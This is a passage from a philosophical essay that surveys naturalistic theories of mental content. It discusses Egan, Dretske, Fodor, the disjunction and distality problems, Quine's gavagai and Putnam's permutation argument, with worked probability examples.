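The other kind, cognitive content, concerns things like edges, flies and the position of a hand. It is what most people have in mind when they say that a brain state represents something, and Egan thinks that it depends partly on the theorist's purposes. For example, the state that makes a frog flick out its tongue correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things in the frog's normal surroundings. A biologist explaining the frog's place in its environment may say that the state represents flies, while one explaining how the frog's eyes work may prefer to say that it represents small dark moving things. In Egan's view, neither is the single correct content.

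She also tells a story about a textbook on a visual mechanism called Visua, which responds to the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows, and this helps its owner see just as well. The textbook's author is asked to write an edition that will sell on both planets. He can't say that the mechanism represents edges or that it represents shadows, so he says that it represents "edgedows", a property that covers both. The new edition is accurate, but readers find it tiresome and sales on Earth fall. The publisher goes back to a separate description for each planet, though nothing in the mechanism has changed.

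Scientists can't assign content to brain states at will. You can make a salt shaker stand for Madagascar without its having any connection with the island, but a scientist could justify saying that a brain state represents share prices only if the state tracked the market, as Egan notes. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan calls the things that neural activity correlates with "objective determinants of content", as distinct from the content itself. The gloss also leaves room for error. If we are trying to explain how an animal sees objects, and dim light makes a shadow set off its edge detector, the detector has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though its mathematics may have been correct.

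The researchers' labels for the states of the Manhattan network could be a gloss of this kind. On Egan's view, their interest in navigation would be part of why "corner" is the right word.

In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book in which Egan develops her position, Orlandi (2026) objects that the frog example doesn't support Egan's conclusion. Even if we may be unable to say exactly what the frog's state represents, it doesn't follow that the state represents nothing, or that what it represents is up to us. I think this is right. A state can have a somewhat indefinite content in its own right, just as a hill can be real without a sharp edge. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) opposes Egan more directly, arguing that content does help explain the phenomena studied in some areas of neuroscience.

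But suppose Egan is right about frogs. The scientist who writes the gloss wants to explain how frogs feed, and believes her readers know what a fly is. This desire and belief have content, and the gloss depends on them, so we still need to explain where their content comes from.

If Egan's account covers only the states inside visual systems and similar systems, there is no regress. The scientist's thoughts have content, and some other theory must explain how. Egan's earlier work fits this reading fairly well, since she counts the intentionality of our thoughts among the things that cognitive science tries to explain and does not claim that it has succeeded.

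Egan goes further in her more recent work. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that mental states have meaning "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss", and her book applies this to ordinary beliefs. She compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. When we say that the soup is at 60°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, without implying that the soup contains a number. Likewise, when we say that Joan believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out whatever in Joan causes her to take an umbrella.

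The comparison explains well how a state can be real before anyone describes it, just as soup was hot before there were thermometers. But on this view, Joan has only a complex of causes before anyone describes her, and the content comes with the description. The description must then have content of its own, or it would be only a noise people make when they see Joan's umbrella. If it gets that content from the speaker's beliefs, and those beliefs have content only relative to somebody's gloss, the regress returns.

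A reader raised a related worry under Egan's summary. He said that scientists start by describing an animal as seeing or catching prey, so the idea of content is there from the beginning. Egan replied that a theory can explain something described in terms of content without using content in the explanation. That is a fair answer about the theory, but it doesn't cover the person doing the describing.

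Chirimuuta argues in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* that if scientists agree in advance to explain the mind only by its causes, their explanations will not mention meanings. This omission results from their choice of method and gives us no reason to think that meanings are less real than causes. Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that we don't have to choose between the scientific picture of ourselves and the everyday one. If the everyday picture is sound, then scientists' purposes do have content, but what gives them that content remains largely unexplained.

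Someone who likes Egan's approach might look for help in *Egocentric Content* (2017), which starts from the fact that it's almost impossible to be wrong when you say "'dogs', as I use it, means dogs". Perhaps a scientist needs no one to interpret her own words and thoughts, because she simply uses them and describes everybody else's by comparison. But this explains why she can so easily say what her word means, not why it means anything, since she has to use "dogs" meaningfully in order to say it.

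The remaining possibility is to give up content wherever it is only a gloss. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of mental representations is just convenient labelling, then some forms of cognition have no content at all. This could be true of the frog, but it is much harder to accept about the people who do the labelling.

### Mendelovici on what thinkers take themselves to mean

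A thinker might also give her own thoughts their content. Angela Mendelovici holds that all original content is conscious content. Her view faces a problem, because little seems to be present to consciousness when we think about complicated things. For example, a woman in New York may think "My dentist is in Midtown" while hurrying for a train, with only the words and a faint sense of somewhere busy passing through her mind. We would still ordinarily say that she had a thought about a definite part of Manhattan.

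Mendelovici answers that the thought has a thin content of its own, and that the woman takes it to mean something richer. It is enough that she would, on reflection, accept thoughts such as "By 'Midtown' I mean the part of Manhattan between 34th Street and 59th Street." She doesn't have to explicitly decide on that meaning. Her disposition to accept such thoughts gives the hurried thought the richer content as well, in a derived way.

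This is like writing a map legend for one's own thoughts, and it is plausible for many of them. We often think in shorthand, and we are the natural people to ask what it stood for. The view also allows for differences between people. A visitor who would explain "Midtown" only as "where the tall buildings are" may have had a poorer thought than the resident, although both used the same word in thinking.

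The legend has to be in a language that she understands, though. Her explanation of "Midtown" uses the ideas of a street, of Manhattan and of being between two things. Suppose that each of these ideas was also thin, and had its richer content only because of what she would say about it on reflection. Those further explanations would use ideas whose content would need explaining in turn. Not all the content of her thoughts can come from what she takes them to mean, because taking one content to amount to another requires thoughts that already specify the second. Appealing to dispositions doesn't avoid this, because a disposition to accept an explanation helps only if the explanation would have a content when she accepted it.

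Mendelovici agrees that there must be a base of original content, which she locates in consciousness. Her view is therefore a theory of how we build on content we already have, and how much it can explain depends on how rich the base is. If conscious experience supplies only colours, shapes, sounds and a few other simple contents, it isn't obvious that any combination of them would give the woman the idea of a dentist. If experience supplies much more, she has less need to take her thoughts to mean anything beyond what they already mean.

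### Whether every cognitive state needs original content

Even if some mental content is derived and some is original, one might think that a state must have original content to be properly cognitive. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defended a requirement like this in reply to an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers.

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto wants to go too, but he has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes everything important. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Adams and Aizawa objected that the ink in the notebook has only derived content, because it stands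 for 53rd Street through the conventions of written English. They said that cognitive processes involve representations with non-derived content, and that this is one difference between minds and notebooks.

Clark replied that we can use conventional signs in our heads. Students of logic learn to draw overlapping circles to stand for overlapping groups, and with practice they can solve a problem by imagining the circles. This is clearly thinking, but the overlap stands for the groups' shared members only by convention. So it seems that a cognitive state can have derived content.

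Adams and Aizawa answered that a convention about circles on paper doesn't automatically fix the content of anything in the head. The image might represent circles without any convention, while the student has a further thought, with original content, about the groups. This description is possible, but the image would still have derived content, because the student uses it to stand for the groups, and it would have stood for something else if she had learned a different convention. It is more natural to say that the image represents both circles and groups, and that the first content is original (or at least not stipulated) and the second is derived.

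They had in any case conceded that it was unclear how much original content a cognitive process must involve. Otto's notebook is excluded if every part of the process must have original content, but it could qualify if only some part must, because Otto's brain has plenty. The regress argument doesn't settle the question. Its conclusion is only that there must be some original content somewhere, which sets no limit on how much derived content a mind can contain.

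We could also try to say what makes a representation mental without mentioning where its content comes from. In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) proposes roughly that a representation is mental if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards the things it represents, and does so thanks to distinctively cognitive processing, such as certain kinds of learning. The student's imagined circles could meet these conditions. The ink may meet them if the relevant system is Otto together with his notebook, but not if it is Otto alone, and Clark and his critics disagreed about which system is the relevant one.

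## Content from causes and information

If stipulation can't give all our thoughts their content, something else must. In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert looks to theories on which a mental state gets its content from its causes, or from the information it carries about them.

Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic Representation*, argues that a naturalistic account of reference must ultimately rest on causation. We may be able to think about paediatricians because we associate them with doctors, but that doesn't explain how we can think about doctors. Some concepts must be connected to the world directly, and Devitt believes causation is the only direct connection a naturalist should find appealing. A theory could appeal to the cause of a particular thought, to whatever reliably causes thoughts of that type, or to the purpose of such thoughts, if it can be explained by natural selection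 or something similar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of explaining content by its causes with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

### Why the simplest account leaves no room for error

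On the simplest causal account, a state represents whatever causes it, so Joan was not wrong about the fox she took for a cat. Suppose she also has a brain state, B, that usually occurs when she sees a horse, and one evening at dusk a cow causes it. On this account, B represents that a horse or a cow at dusk is present, so she has again made no mistake.

Besides cows, other unwanted causes of B might include a drug, an electrode, or the question "What do jockeys ride?" When Joan does see a horse, the light on her retina is also a cause of B. A causal theory needs a principle for deciding which causes fix B's content, and the principle can't depend on already knowing what B is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on one.

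### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske tried to supply such a principle in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, quotes the question he asked there: "Can you bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour?" His main ingredient was information, which he defined in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

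Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1, and Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

The vertical bar means "given", and k is what the receiver already knows about s. The signal must therefore guarantee that s is F, and this must not have been certain from k alone.

To see why k matters, suppose a stable hand knows that a horse is in one of two barns. When she finds the first empty, she learns that the horse is in the second. If she tells a visitor only that the first barn is empty, he doesn't learn where the horse is, because he doesn't know there were only two places to look. Information usually passes along a chain of signals, but Rupert notes that on Dretske's definition it may not if the receivers start with different information.

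A naturalistic theory can't leave knowledge in its definition, as Dretske recognised. Let us suppose that some fixed facts about Joan's surroundings can replace k. The probabilities can't be anybody's degrees of confidence either, because confidence is itself a state with content. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, say that such a theory needs objective probabilities of some sort, such as frequencies.

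Now suppose that B has occurred 100 times. Horses caused 95 of these firings, and cows at dusk caused the other five. If we take the frequencies as probabilities, then

Pr(horse | B) = 95/100 = 0.95

Pr(cow at dusk | B) = 5/100 = 0.05

Pr(horse or cow at dusk | B) = (95 + 5)/100 = 1.

Joan often sees neither a horse nor a cow at dusk, so the probability of "horse or cow at dusk" was below 1 before B occurred. B therefore carries the information that a horse or a cow at dusk is present, but not that a horse is present. If B's content is the information it carries, Joan was right all 100 times, which is the disjunction problem again.

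If we lowered the required probability to 0.95, "horse" would qualify, but so would "horse or cow at dusk", which has the higher probability. An "or" statement is true whenever either part is, so its probability can't be lower than that of either part. Roche and Sober also point out that any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary, since nobody has a good reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.949.

The definition also allows contents that are too general. Mammals caused all 100 firings, so B carries the information that a mammal is present, but Joan could think about horses without knowing what a mammal is. Dretske therefore added, roughly, that a state's content is the most specific information it carries. This excludes "mammal", because "horse or cow" is more specific. It still doesn't make "horse" the content, because B never carried the information that a horse is present.

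### How far away the content is

Light from a horse produces a pattern on Joan's retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and these signals produce B. Suppose B occurs only when there is a horse-like pattern on her retina. Then Pr(horse-like pattern | B) = 1, so B carries information about that pattern. On Dretske's definition, the pattern is as good a candidate for B's content as the horse or anything else in the field.

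This is the problem of distance, or the distality problem. Horses and cows are alternative causes of B, while the animal and the retinal pattern are both present when B occurs, at different points on one causal chain. A theory may allow thoughts about retinas, since eye doctors have them. But, as Roche and Sober say, it is wrong if it implies that nobody ever has a belief about anything outside her own body.

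The problem remains even if horses produce many different retinal patterns, depending on their angle and distance. Suppose there are fifty such patterns and each occurred in two of the 100 firings. The probability of any particular pattern, given B, is only 0.02, far below the 0.95 for a horse, but the probability that one of the fifty occurred is still 1. Roche and Sober give essentially this answer to a referee who suggested that the variety of retinal states might solve the problem.

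Peter Schulte has proposed that a perceptual state represents something out in the world only if a perceptual constancy mechanism produced it, and he adds two further conditions. One such mechanism corrects for distance, so a horse walking away doesn't seem to shrink even though its image on the retina does. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the central idea is a restricted version of one Dretske had in 1986, that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction, and that a condition he adds to deal with a disjunction problem is ad hoc. Constancy does explain why the horse is a better candidate for what the state represents than any one image of it, but we would still need a reason to prefer the horse to the whole collection of images.

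### Normal conditions and Dretske's learning period

Most people's first thought about the cow is that dusk is a bad time for identifying animals. Dennis Stampe, an early defender of causal theories, appealed to normal conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings indicate twelve years of growth unless some year was too harsh for a ring to form. Similarly, B might represent whatever causes it under normal conditions. Cows don't cause B in daylight, so B would mean "horse", and Joan would be mistaken at dusk.

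As noted above, it is hard to say which conditions are normal without first deciding what the state is about. Fodor had two other objections. First, the cause of B in daylight is a horse in daylight, and the theory doesn't explain why "in daylight" isn't part of the content. Second, even if B means "horse" in daylight, it could mean "horse or cow" after sunset. To reject this implausible reading, a causal theorist needs a reason that doesn't depend on what B means.

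Dretske answered in 1981 that a state gets its content while the thinker is learning. Suppose a teacher shows the young Joan horses in good light and corrects her when she responds to other animals. By the end of her training, B occurs only when there is a horse, so the probability of a horse, given B, is 1. B now means "horse", and it keeps this content after the lessons stop. Joan meets the 95 horses and five cows after her training, so the five cows cause five mistakes.

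This allows for error and explains why content doesn't change at sunset. But people don't usually finish learning what a horse is at a definite point. Children use a word correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and nobody can say when the learning ended and the mistakes began.

Fodor also asked what would have happened if Joan had seen a cow at dusk just before her training ended. The cow would have produced B, since her brain was the same then as it was a moment later. So she seems to have learned to respond to both horses and cows at dusk, although she happened to see only horses. The teacher may have meant her to learn about horses, but using that to settle B's content makes it depend on the content of the teacher's intention, and the regress begins again.

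Ryder describes Jesse Prinz's version, which avoids this objection by counting only the things that actually caused a person to acquire the concept. Someone who learned from Monarch butterflies has a concept of Monarchs, even if she would have responded the same way to similar-looking Viceroys. No cow at dusk played a part in Joan's lessons, so B means "horse". One problem is that this makes content depend partly on luck. If a single cow had wandered past during an evening lesson, it isn't clear why B shouldn't mean "horse or cow at dusk" for the rest of her life. But history also helps explain how we can think about individuals. A child who has lost a toy wants that toy and not an exact duplicate, and her past dealings with it are an obvious candidate for explaining why.

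Neither version solves the problem of distance. Every horse Joan saw in good light during her training also produced a pattern on her retina. Dretske later appealed to functions.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed that we look at how the causes of B depend on one another. Cows at dusk cause B only because horses do, but horses don't cause B because cows do. More exactly, B means "horse" if

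1. it is a law that horses cause B;
2. anything else that causes B does so only because horses cause B, while horses would still cause B if the other thing didn't; and
3. this dependence holds at the present time, and isn't only a matter of how B came about.

Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor includes the third condition. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but we don't want to say that salivating means "food". That dependence is in the dogs' history, whereas Fodor requires that if food stopped causing salivation, the bell would stop causing it at the same instant.

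The theory seems to give the right answer about Joan. Cows at dusk cause B because they look like horses, so if horses didn't cause B, cows wouldn't either. But if cows had bright stripes that showed at dusk, they would stop causing B, and horses would still cause it. "Horse or cow at dusk" also fails as the content of B, since horses or cows at dusk cause B only because horses do. The five cows therefore caused mistakes. Fodor reaches this result without relying on a teacher, a special period of learning or a list of good conditions.

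Several philosophers have asked why such a dependence should exist, since B is a brain event that many things might produce. For perceptual mistakes, Ryder's exposition explains it by the two animals' shared appearance, which is a fact about light and shape rather than meaning. This is a better answer than saying that Joan's thought of a cow leads to B because B means "horse" and she associates cows with horses. That explanation is natural, but it uses the meaning to explain the dependence.

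But the shared appearance creates another difficulty. If all horses turned bright green and no longer caused B, cows at dusk would still look the same and still cause B. Their effect on Joan seems to depend on her response to a certain look, not on horses. Fodor needs us to imagine a different change, in which Joan stops responding to that look. Yet when we ask whether the horses' effect depends on the cows' effect, we change the cows and leave Joan alone. If we changed the animals in both cases, neither effect would depend on the other. A defender could say that we should treat the cases differently because B is for recognising horses, but that assumes what the theory was meant to explain.

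The green horses also raise the problem of distance again. If horses changed their looks, they would stop causing B, but the old retinal pattern would still cause it. If the pattern stopped causing B, horses would stop too, assuming they can affect her only through the pattern. So the horses' causing B depends on the pattern's causing it, and not the reverse. On Fodor's conditions, B therefore means the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar argument about dogs.

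Fodor replied that there is no single pattern on which everything depends. Joan might come to believe that a horse is nearby because of a whinny, a hoofprint or a remark in any language she understands. The list of stimuli is endless, and Fodor thought an endless list could not figure in a law. Ryder finds this reasonable for beliefs that draw on other beliefs, but not for simple perceptual states, which may respond to a fixed range of stimuli. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that many routes might leave no basic law at all. If horses lost one look, they would still cause B by other routes, and if they became unrecognisable, each of the old looks would still cause B. If there is no basic law, nothing satisfies Fodor's conditions, and the theory gives B no content.

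Electrodes are a further problem, since a well-placed one would cause B whether or not horses did, which violates the second condition. Fodor replied to such cases that he had offered only sufficient conditions for content, so a state might fail them and still get its content in some other way. This is consistent, but an electrode could probably produce almost any brain state, so the theory may not apply to any of ours.

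### Choosing the best-matching cause

On statistical accounts, a state represents whichever cause matches it best, even if the match is imperfect. To apply these accounts to Joan, we also need to know about the occasions when B didn't occur. Suppose she has seen 100 horses and 1,900 cows. The horses caused B 95 times, and she missed the other five in thick fog. Ten of the cows appeared at dusk, and five of these caused B. A horse-like pattern appeared on her retina on exactly the 100 occasions when B occurred.

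| Candidate content, X | Times present | Times present with B | Pr(X given B) | Pr(B given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cow at dusk | 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 110 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Horse in clear air | 95 | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Horse-like pattern on the retina | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column gives the probability that the candidate is present when B occurs. A rule that picks the candidate with the highest number in this column picks "horse or cow at dusk" over "horse", for the reason we have already seen. The last column gives the probability that B occurs when the candidate is present. This is higher for "horse" than for "horse or cow at dusk", because adding the cows at dusk adds cases in which B often doesn't occur. In this column, the figure for two exclusive alternatives taken together is an average of their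 separate figures, weighted by how often each is present, so it can't be higher than the higher of the two.

Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith proposed theories that compare the probability in the last column with B's overall probability. According to Roche and Sober, B's content on these theories is the X for which Pr(B | X)/Pr(B) is highest. B's overall probability is 100/2,000, or 0.05, so the ratio is 19 for a horse, 10 for a cow at dusk and about 18 for either, which is the same order as in the last column. Rupert's Best Test Theory uses the last column in a similar way, but applies only to thoughts about natural kinds, such as horses or gold. On this theory, a mental term refers to the kind whose members have been most effective at causing it during the thinker's life.

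The most effective cause need not be the most common one. If Joan moved to a farm where she saw 200 cows at dusk, and half of them caused B, cows would have caused B more often than horses had. But each horse would still be far more likely than each cow to cause B, so B would continue to mean "horse". Both accounts therefore allow for error, even when errors outnumber correct cases.

They have more trouble with "horse in clear air", which beats "horse" by 1.00 to 0.95 because Joan misses horses only in fog. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. A match is always best when the thinker is well placed to see, so a theory that looks for the best match is likely to include good viewing conditions in the content. Rupert can exclude "horse in clear air" because horses in clear air aren't a natural kind. Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*,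 doubt that he needs the restriction to natural kinds to block the disjunction problem, and the figures for "horse or cow at dusk" support them. But he does need some restriction to exclude "horse in clear air".

The retinal pattern also scores 1.00, and this time the numbers illustrate a general result. Let C be the pattern and X the horse. Suppose that X affects B only by way of C, so that once we know whether the pattern is there, learning whether there is a horse tells us nothing more about B. Then

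Pr(B | X) = Pr(B | C) × Pr(C | X) + Pr(B | not C) × Pr(not C | X).

For Joan this is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. The formula is a weighted average of B's probability with the pattern and its probability without it. Since B is more likely with the pattern, and horses sometimes fail to produce the pattern, the average must be lower than Pr(B | C). B is therefore always more likely given the pattern than given a horse, and it may be even more likely given something later in the chain, such as a signal in the optic nerve.

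Roche and Sober examined eight basic rules that fix content by probabilities alone, and 240 combinations of them. Some of the rules can allow for error. A rule based on the fourth column can also favour the distant object in some cases, for instance if B sometimes occurs without the pattern when a horse is near. But no rule or combination can solve both the disjunction problem and the problem of distance.

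Roche and Sober found another rule that passes both tests, which subtracts the square of X's prior probability from the square of its probability given B. They don't recommend it, since nobody has explained why we should square the probabilities. It also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which each alternative makes the state more likely, as horses and cows at dusk do for Joan. For "horse" the result is 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.90, and for "horse or cow at dusk" it is 1² − 0.055², or about 0.997. They still think philosophers should keep working on such theories.

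Rupert's theory relies on probabilities, but it also requires that whatever a thought refers to be a natural kind. This requirement can exclude retinal patterns, which presumably aren't natural kinds. However, the theory doesn't explain thoughts about saddles or bridges, which aren't natural kinds either. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a child who has heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" more often than she has met pigs. The question may make her think of pigs more reliably than pigs do. If questions form a linguistic natural kind, then on Rupert's theory her thought refers to the question. Electrodes are a smaller problem for Rupert than for Fodor, because Rupert counts only what has actually happened to the thinker, and most people have never had an electrode in their brain.

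### Constant errors and missing causes

A theory of content can more easily allow Joan to be wrong five times in a hundred than allow a state that is always wrong. Angela Mendelovici argues that it should also allow the second case, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. Suppose people have a state that represents things as intrinsically heavy, as if weight belonged to the object itself, wherever it was. Nothing is heavy in this way, but the same objects on Earth produce the state every time. The state would explain why someone expected a boulder to be as hard to lift on the Moon as on Earth. A theory that derives a state's content from a core of correct cases has no such cases to use here, and is likely to imply that the state represents some property the boulder really has. The state would then be correct, and would no longer explain what the person expected.

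Unicorns don't exist, so they have never caused anyone to think of them. A defender of Fodor's theory might appeal to a law about what unicorns would cause if they existed. This doesn't help explain thoughts about Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in, because laws connect properties and Vulcan would have been an individual. The number seven exists, on many views, but it doesn't cause anything.

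Causal theorists usually reply that they are offering only sufficient conditions, and that some thoughts get their content in other ways. For instance, the idea of a unicorn might consist of the ideas of a horse and a horn, each with an ordinary causal history. This is plausible for unicorns, but Ryder doubts that it will work in general, because philosophers have a poor record of defining ideas in terms of simpler ones, and people can often think about a thing without knowing what distinguishes it from everything else.

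## Why causes and structure may leave reference undetermined

Even if somebody found a causal rule that counted Joan's five responses to cows as mistakes and also excluded the pattern on her retina, her brain state B might still not be about horses. Whenever a horse is present, several other things are present in the same place, and a rule that separates horses from cows may not separate horses from these other things.

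### Rabbits and their undetached parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the linguist has also seen undetached rabbit parts, such as the ears and legs, and a few seconds of the animal's life, which Quine called a rabbit stage. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these.

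Quine was writing about translation, but the same reasoning threatens causal theories of content:

1. On a causal theory, a state's content depends only on its causal or statistical relations to things in the world.
2. If a state has such a relation to a rabbit, it has the same relation to the rabbit's undetached parts and to the current stage of its life.
3. Therefore, a causal theory can't make the state's content "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage".

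Joan saw 100 horses, and 95 of them caused B. Undetached horse parts were present on the same 100 occasions and no others. The probability of B is therefore 0.95 given horses or given undetached horse parts, and all the other probabilities match as well. No rule that uses only these probabilities can establish that B refers to horses rather than to undetached horse parts. Fodor's theory has the same problem, because we would have to imagine undetached horse parts losing their effect on Joan while horses kept theirs, and it is hard to see what change could do that.

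The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would favour the whole rabbit only if the native expression he uses for "the same" does mean that. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who was talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. Quine still expected the linguist to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim behind this choice, that a short expression is likely to refer to an enduring object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. Quine thought this was a practical habit of translators, with no objective fact behind it.

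In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero asked the readers of a philosophy blog whether the attempt to explain content naturalistically had failed, and several of them cited this problem. Egan wrote that the proposed naturalistic relations connect mental states to cow stages, or undetached cow parts, as much as to cows. Daniel Weiskopf thought the problem was probably unsolvable with the resources naturalists allow themselves.

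Ryder disputed premise 2. Protons attract electrons, and no physicist would say instead that undetached parts of protons do. Similarly, if animals have a visual system for following moving objects, the most natural explanation of why they have it is in terms of objects, not their undetached parts. Ryder admitted that a critic could accuse him of assuming what he needed to prove. But he thought the critic would have to deny that any way of dividing up the world is better than another for explaining causes, which would make as much trouble for physics as for the theory of content.

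This is a good reply to the suggestion that all candidates are equally good causes. However, the best causal explanation doesn't always favour the whole animal. Light reached Joan from the side of the horse facing her, and the far side contributed nothing, so the most exact account of what produced B may include only part of the horse's surface. Ryder avoids this by asking why animals have the system rather than what set it off on one occasion, so his reply relies on biological function as well as causation.

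Eric Thomson, another contributor to Gualtiero's discussion, thought that experiments might help. People with a brain disorder called simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, and what they see as one thing is evidence of how the visual system divides up a scene. Thomson also imagined showing people a film in which parts of a rabbit come together and separate. If a tracking system responded once to the joined parts and twice to the separated ones, it would seem to be following whole things, which would count against the view that it tracks ears and legs individually. But a system that responded once to each connected collection of rabbit parts would behave the same way, so the experiment couldn't rule out every rival interpretation.

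Quine's example therefore shows that causal theorists need a principle for choosing between candidates that never occur apart, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Naming a tiger

A related difficulty affects names. Papic reports that Kim Sterelny called it the "qua problem" in 1983, from the Latin word for "as". Suppose an explorer points at an unfamiliar animal and says, "Let's call that a tiger." On one kind of causal theory, our word "tiger" refers to tigers because a chain of speakers links our use of it to an occasion like this. But the animal was also a cat, a mammal and a striped thing, and the explorer could see only its surface, so she was in contact with all of these at once. If that contact alone fixes what the word refers to, nothing determines whether she named the animal as a tiger, as a mammal or as a surface.

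Some of these candidates become less plausible as she keeps using the word. If she refuses to apply it to a bear, it probably doesn't mean "mammal", and if she refuses to apply it to a tiger-skin rug, it probably doesn't mean "striped surface". But both refusals are consistent with "surface of a living tiger".

Papic notes that the philosopher Max Deutsch calls the disjunction problem a variety of the qua problem. The two are alike, but the qua problem would remain even if nobody ever made an error. Joan makes a mistake when she takes a cow for a horse, but the explorer makes none, since a tiger is a mammal.

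The explorer very likely knew that animals come in species and wanted to name this animal's species. But then the name gets its reference partly from her thoughts about animals and species, and we have to explain what those thoughts refer to. An infant's first concepts can't all depend on earlier ones in this way. The qua problem therefore shows that pointing and causal contact aren't enough without some way of classifying things, and that at least some of this classifying must come before any thoughts about categories.

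### Putnam's permutation argument

The rival contents so far have all involved something physically close to the expected referent, such as an undetached part of a rabbit instead of the whole rabbit. Hilary Putnam argued that if we consider only which sentences are true, a word could just as well refer to something unconnected with what we take it to mean.

Suppose a world contains only a horse named Dobbin, a cow named Daisy and a dog named Rex, and Rex is chasing Daisy. A permutation replaces each thing in a collection with a thing from the same collection, never using the same replacement twice. Ours replaces Dobbin with Daisy, Daisy with Rex, and Rex with Dobbin. We then reinterpret every word by this rule.

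| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dobbin" | Dobbin | Daisy |
| "Daisy" | Daisy | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Dobbin |
| "is a horse" | true of Dobbin | true of Daisy |
| "has hooves" | true of Dobbin and Daisy | true of Daisy and Rex |
| "is chasing" | true of Rex and Daisy, in that order | true of Dobbin and Rex, in that order |

"Dobbin is a horse" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is still true on the permuted one, where "Dobbin" refers to Daisy and "is a horse" is true of Daisy. "Rex has hooves" is false on both interpretations, because on the permuted one "Rex" refers to Dobbin and "has hooves" is true only of Daisy and Rex. "Rex is chasing Daisy" stays true, since the names now refer to Dobbin and Rex, in that order, and "is chasing" is now true of that pair. "Everything with hooves is a horse" was false because of Daisy and is now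 false because of Rex.

The same thing happens with every sentence. A predicate is now true of a name's new referent exactly when it used to be true of the old one, because we changed what names refer to and what predicates are true of by the same rule, which never sends two animals to the same animal. Words like "not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to, which haven't changed. "Everything" and "something" still range over the same three animals.

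Three things have six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place, so our tiny language has five rival interpretations. With ten things, it would have 3,628,799.

Putnam extended the result to sentences' truth values in possible situations as well as the actual one. He defined two words, "cat*" and "mat*", whose reference depends on the situation. If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat*" refers to cherries and "mat*" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat*" refers to cats and "mat*" to mats. In every other situation, the two words refer to things that are never on one another. "A cat* is on a mat*" is then true in exactly the situations in which "A cat is on a mat" is true. So we could know when a sentence would be true without knowing what its words refer to.

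The argument also needs the premise that nothing constrains reference except the truth of the right sentences. According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not accept that reference is radically indeterminate, but wanted to refute metaphysical realism by showing that it led to this conclusion. In *Realism and Reason*, he described metaphysical realism as the view that the world is independent of any particular representation of it. On that view, even a theory that passed every test we could give it might be false.

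### "Just more theory"

Most people will reply that "Dobbin" refers to Dobbin because of how we came to use the name. We met Dobbin and somebody named him, and Daisy played no part in this.

Putnam answered that this reply is just more theory. It adds a sentence such as "The name 'Dobbin' is causally linked to Dobbin" to everything else we believe, and we can reinterpret that sentence too. Suppose we add the three names to our little world and the permutation maps each name to itself. On the permuted interpretation, "is causally linked to" is true of the name "Dobbin" and Daisy, rather than the name and the horse. The new sentence is therefore true on that interpretation, and we seem no closer to excluding it.

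Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a causal constraint is, and credited Devitt with making the point before him. The constraint requires each name to actually have the right causal link to the thing it refers to, not just that our sentence about causal links come out true. On the permuted interpretation, "Dobbin" refers to Daisy, who has no such link to the name, so the interpretation fails regardless of what the words "causally linked" mean under it.

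Putnam could still ask what "causally linked" refers to in Lewis's own reply. If Lewis names another constraint, Putnam can ask what those words refer to, and so on. Lewis admits that nobody can win an argument under these rules. But he says an account of reference can be correct, and its words can refer because of the very facts it describes, even if it can't convince an opponent who questions every word.

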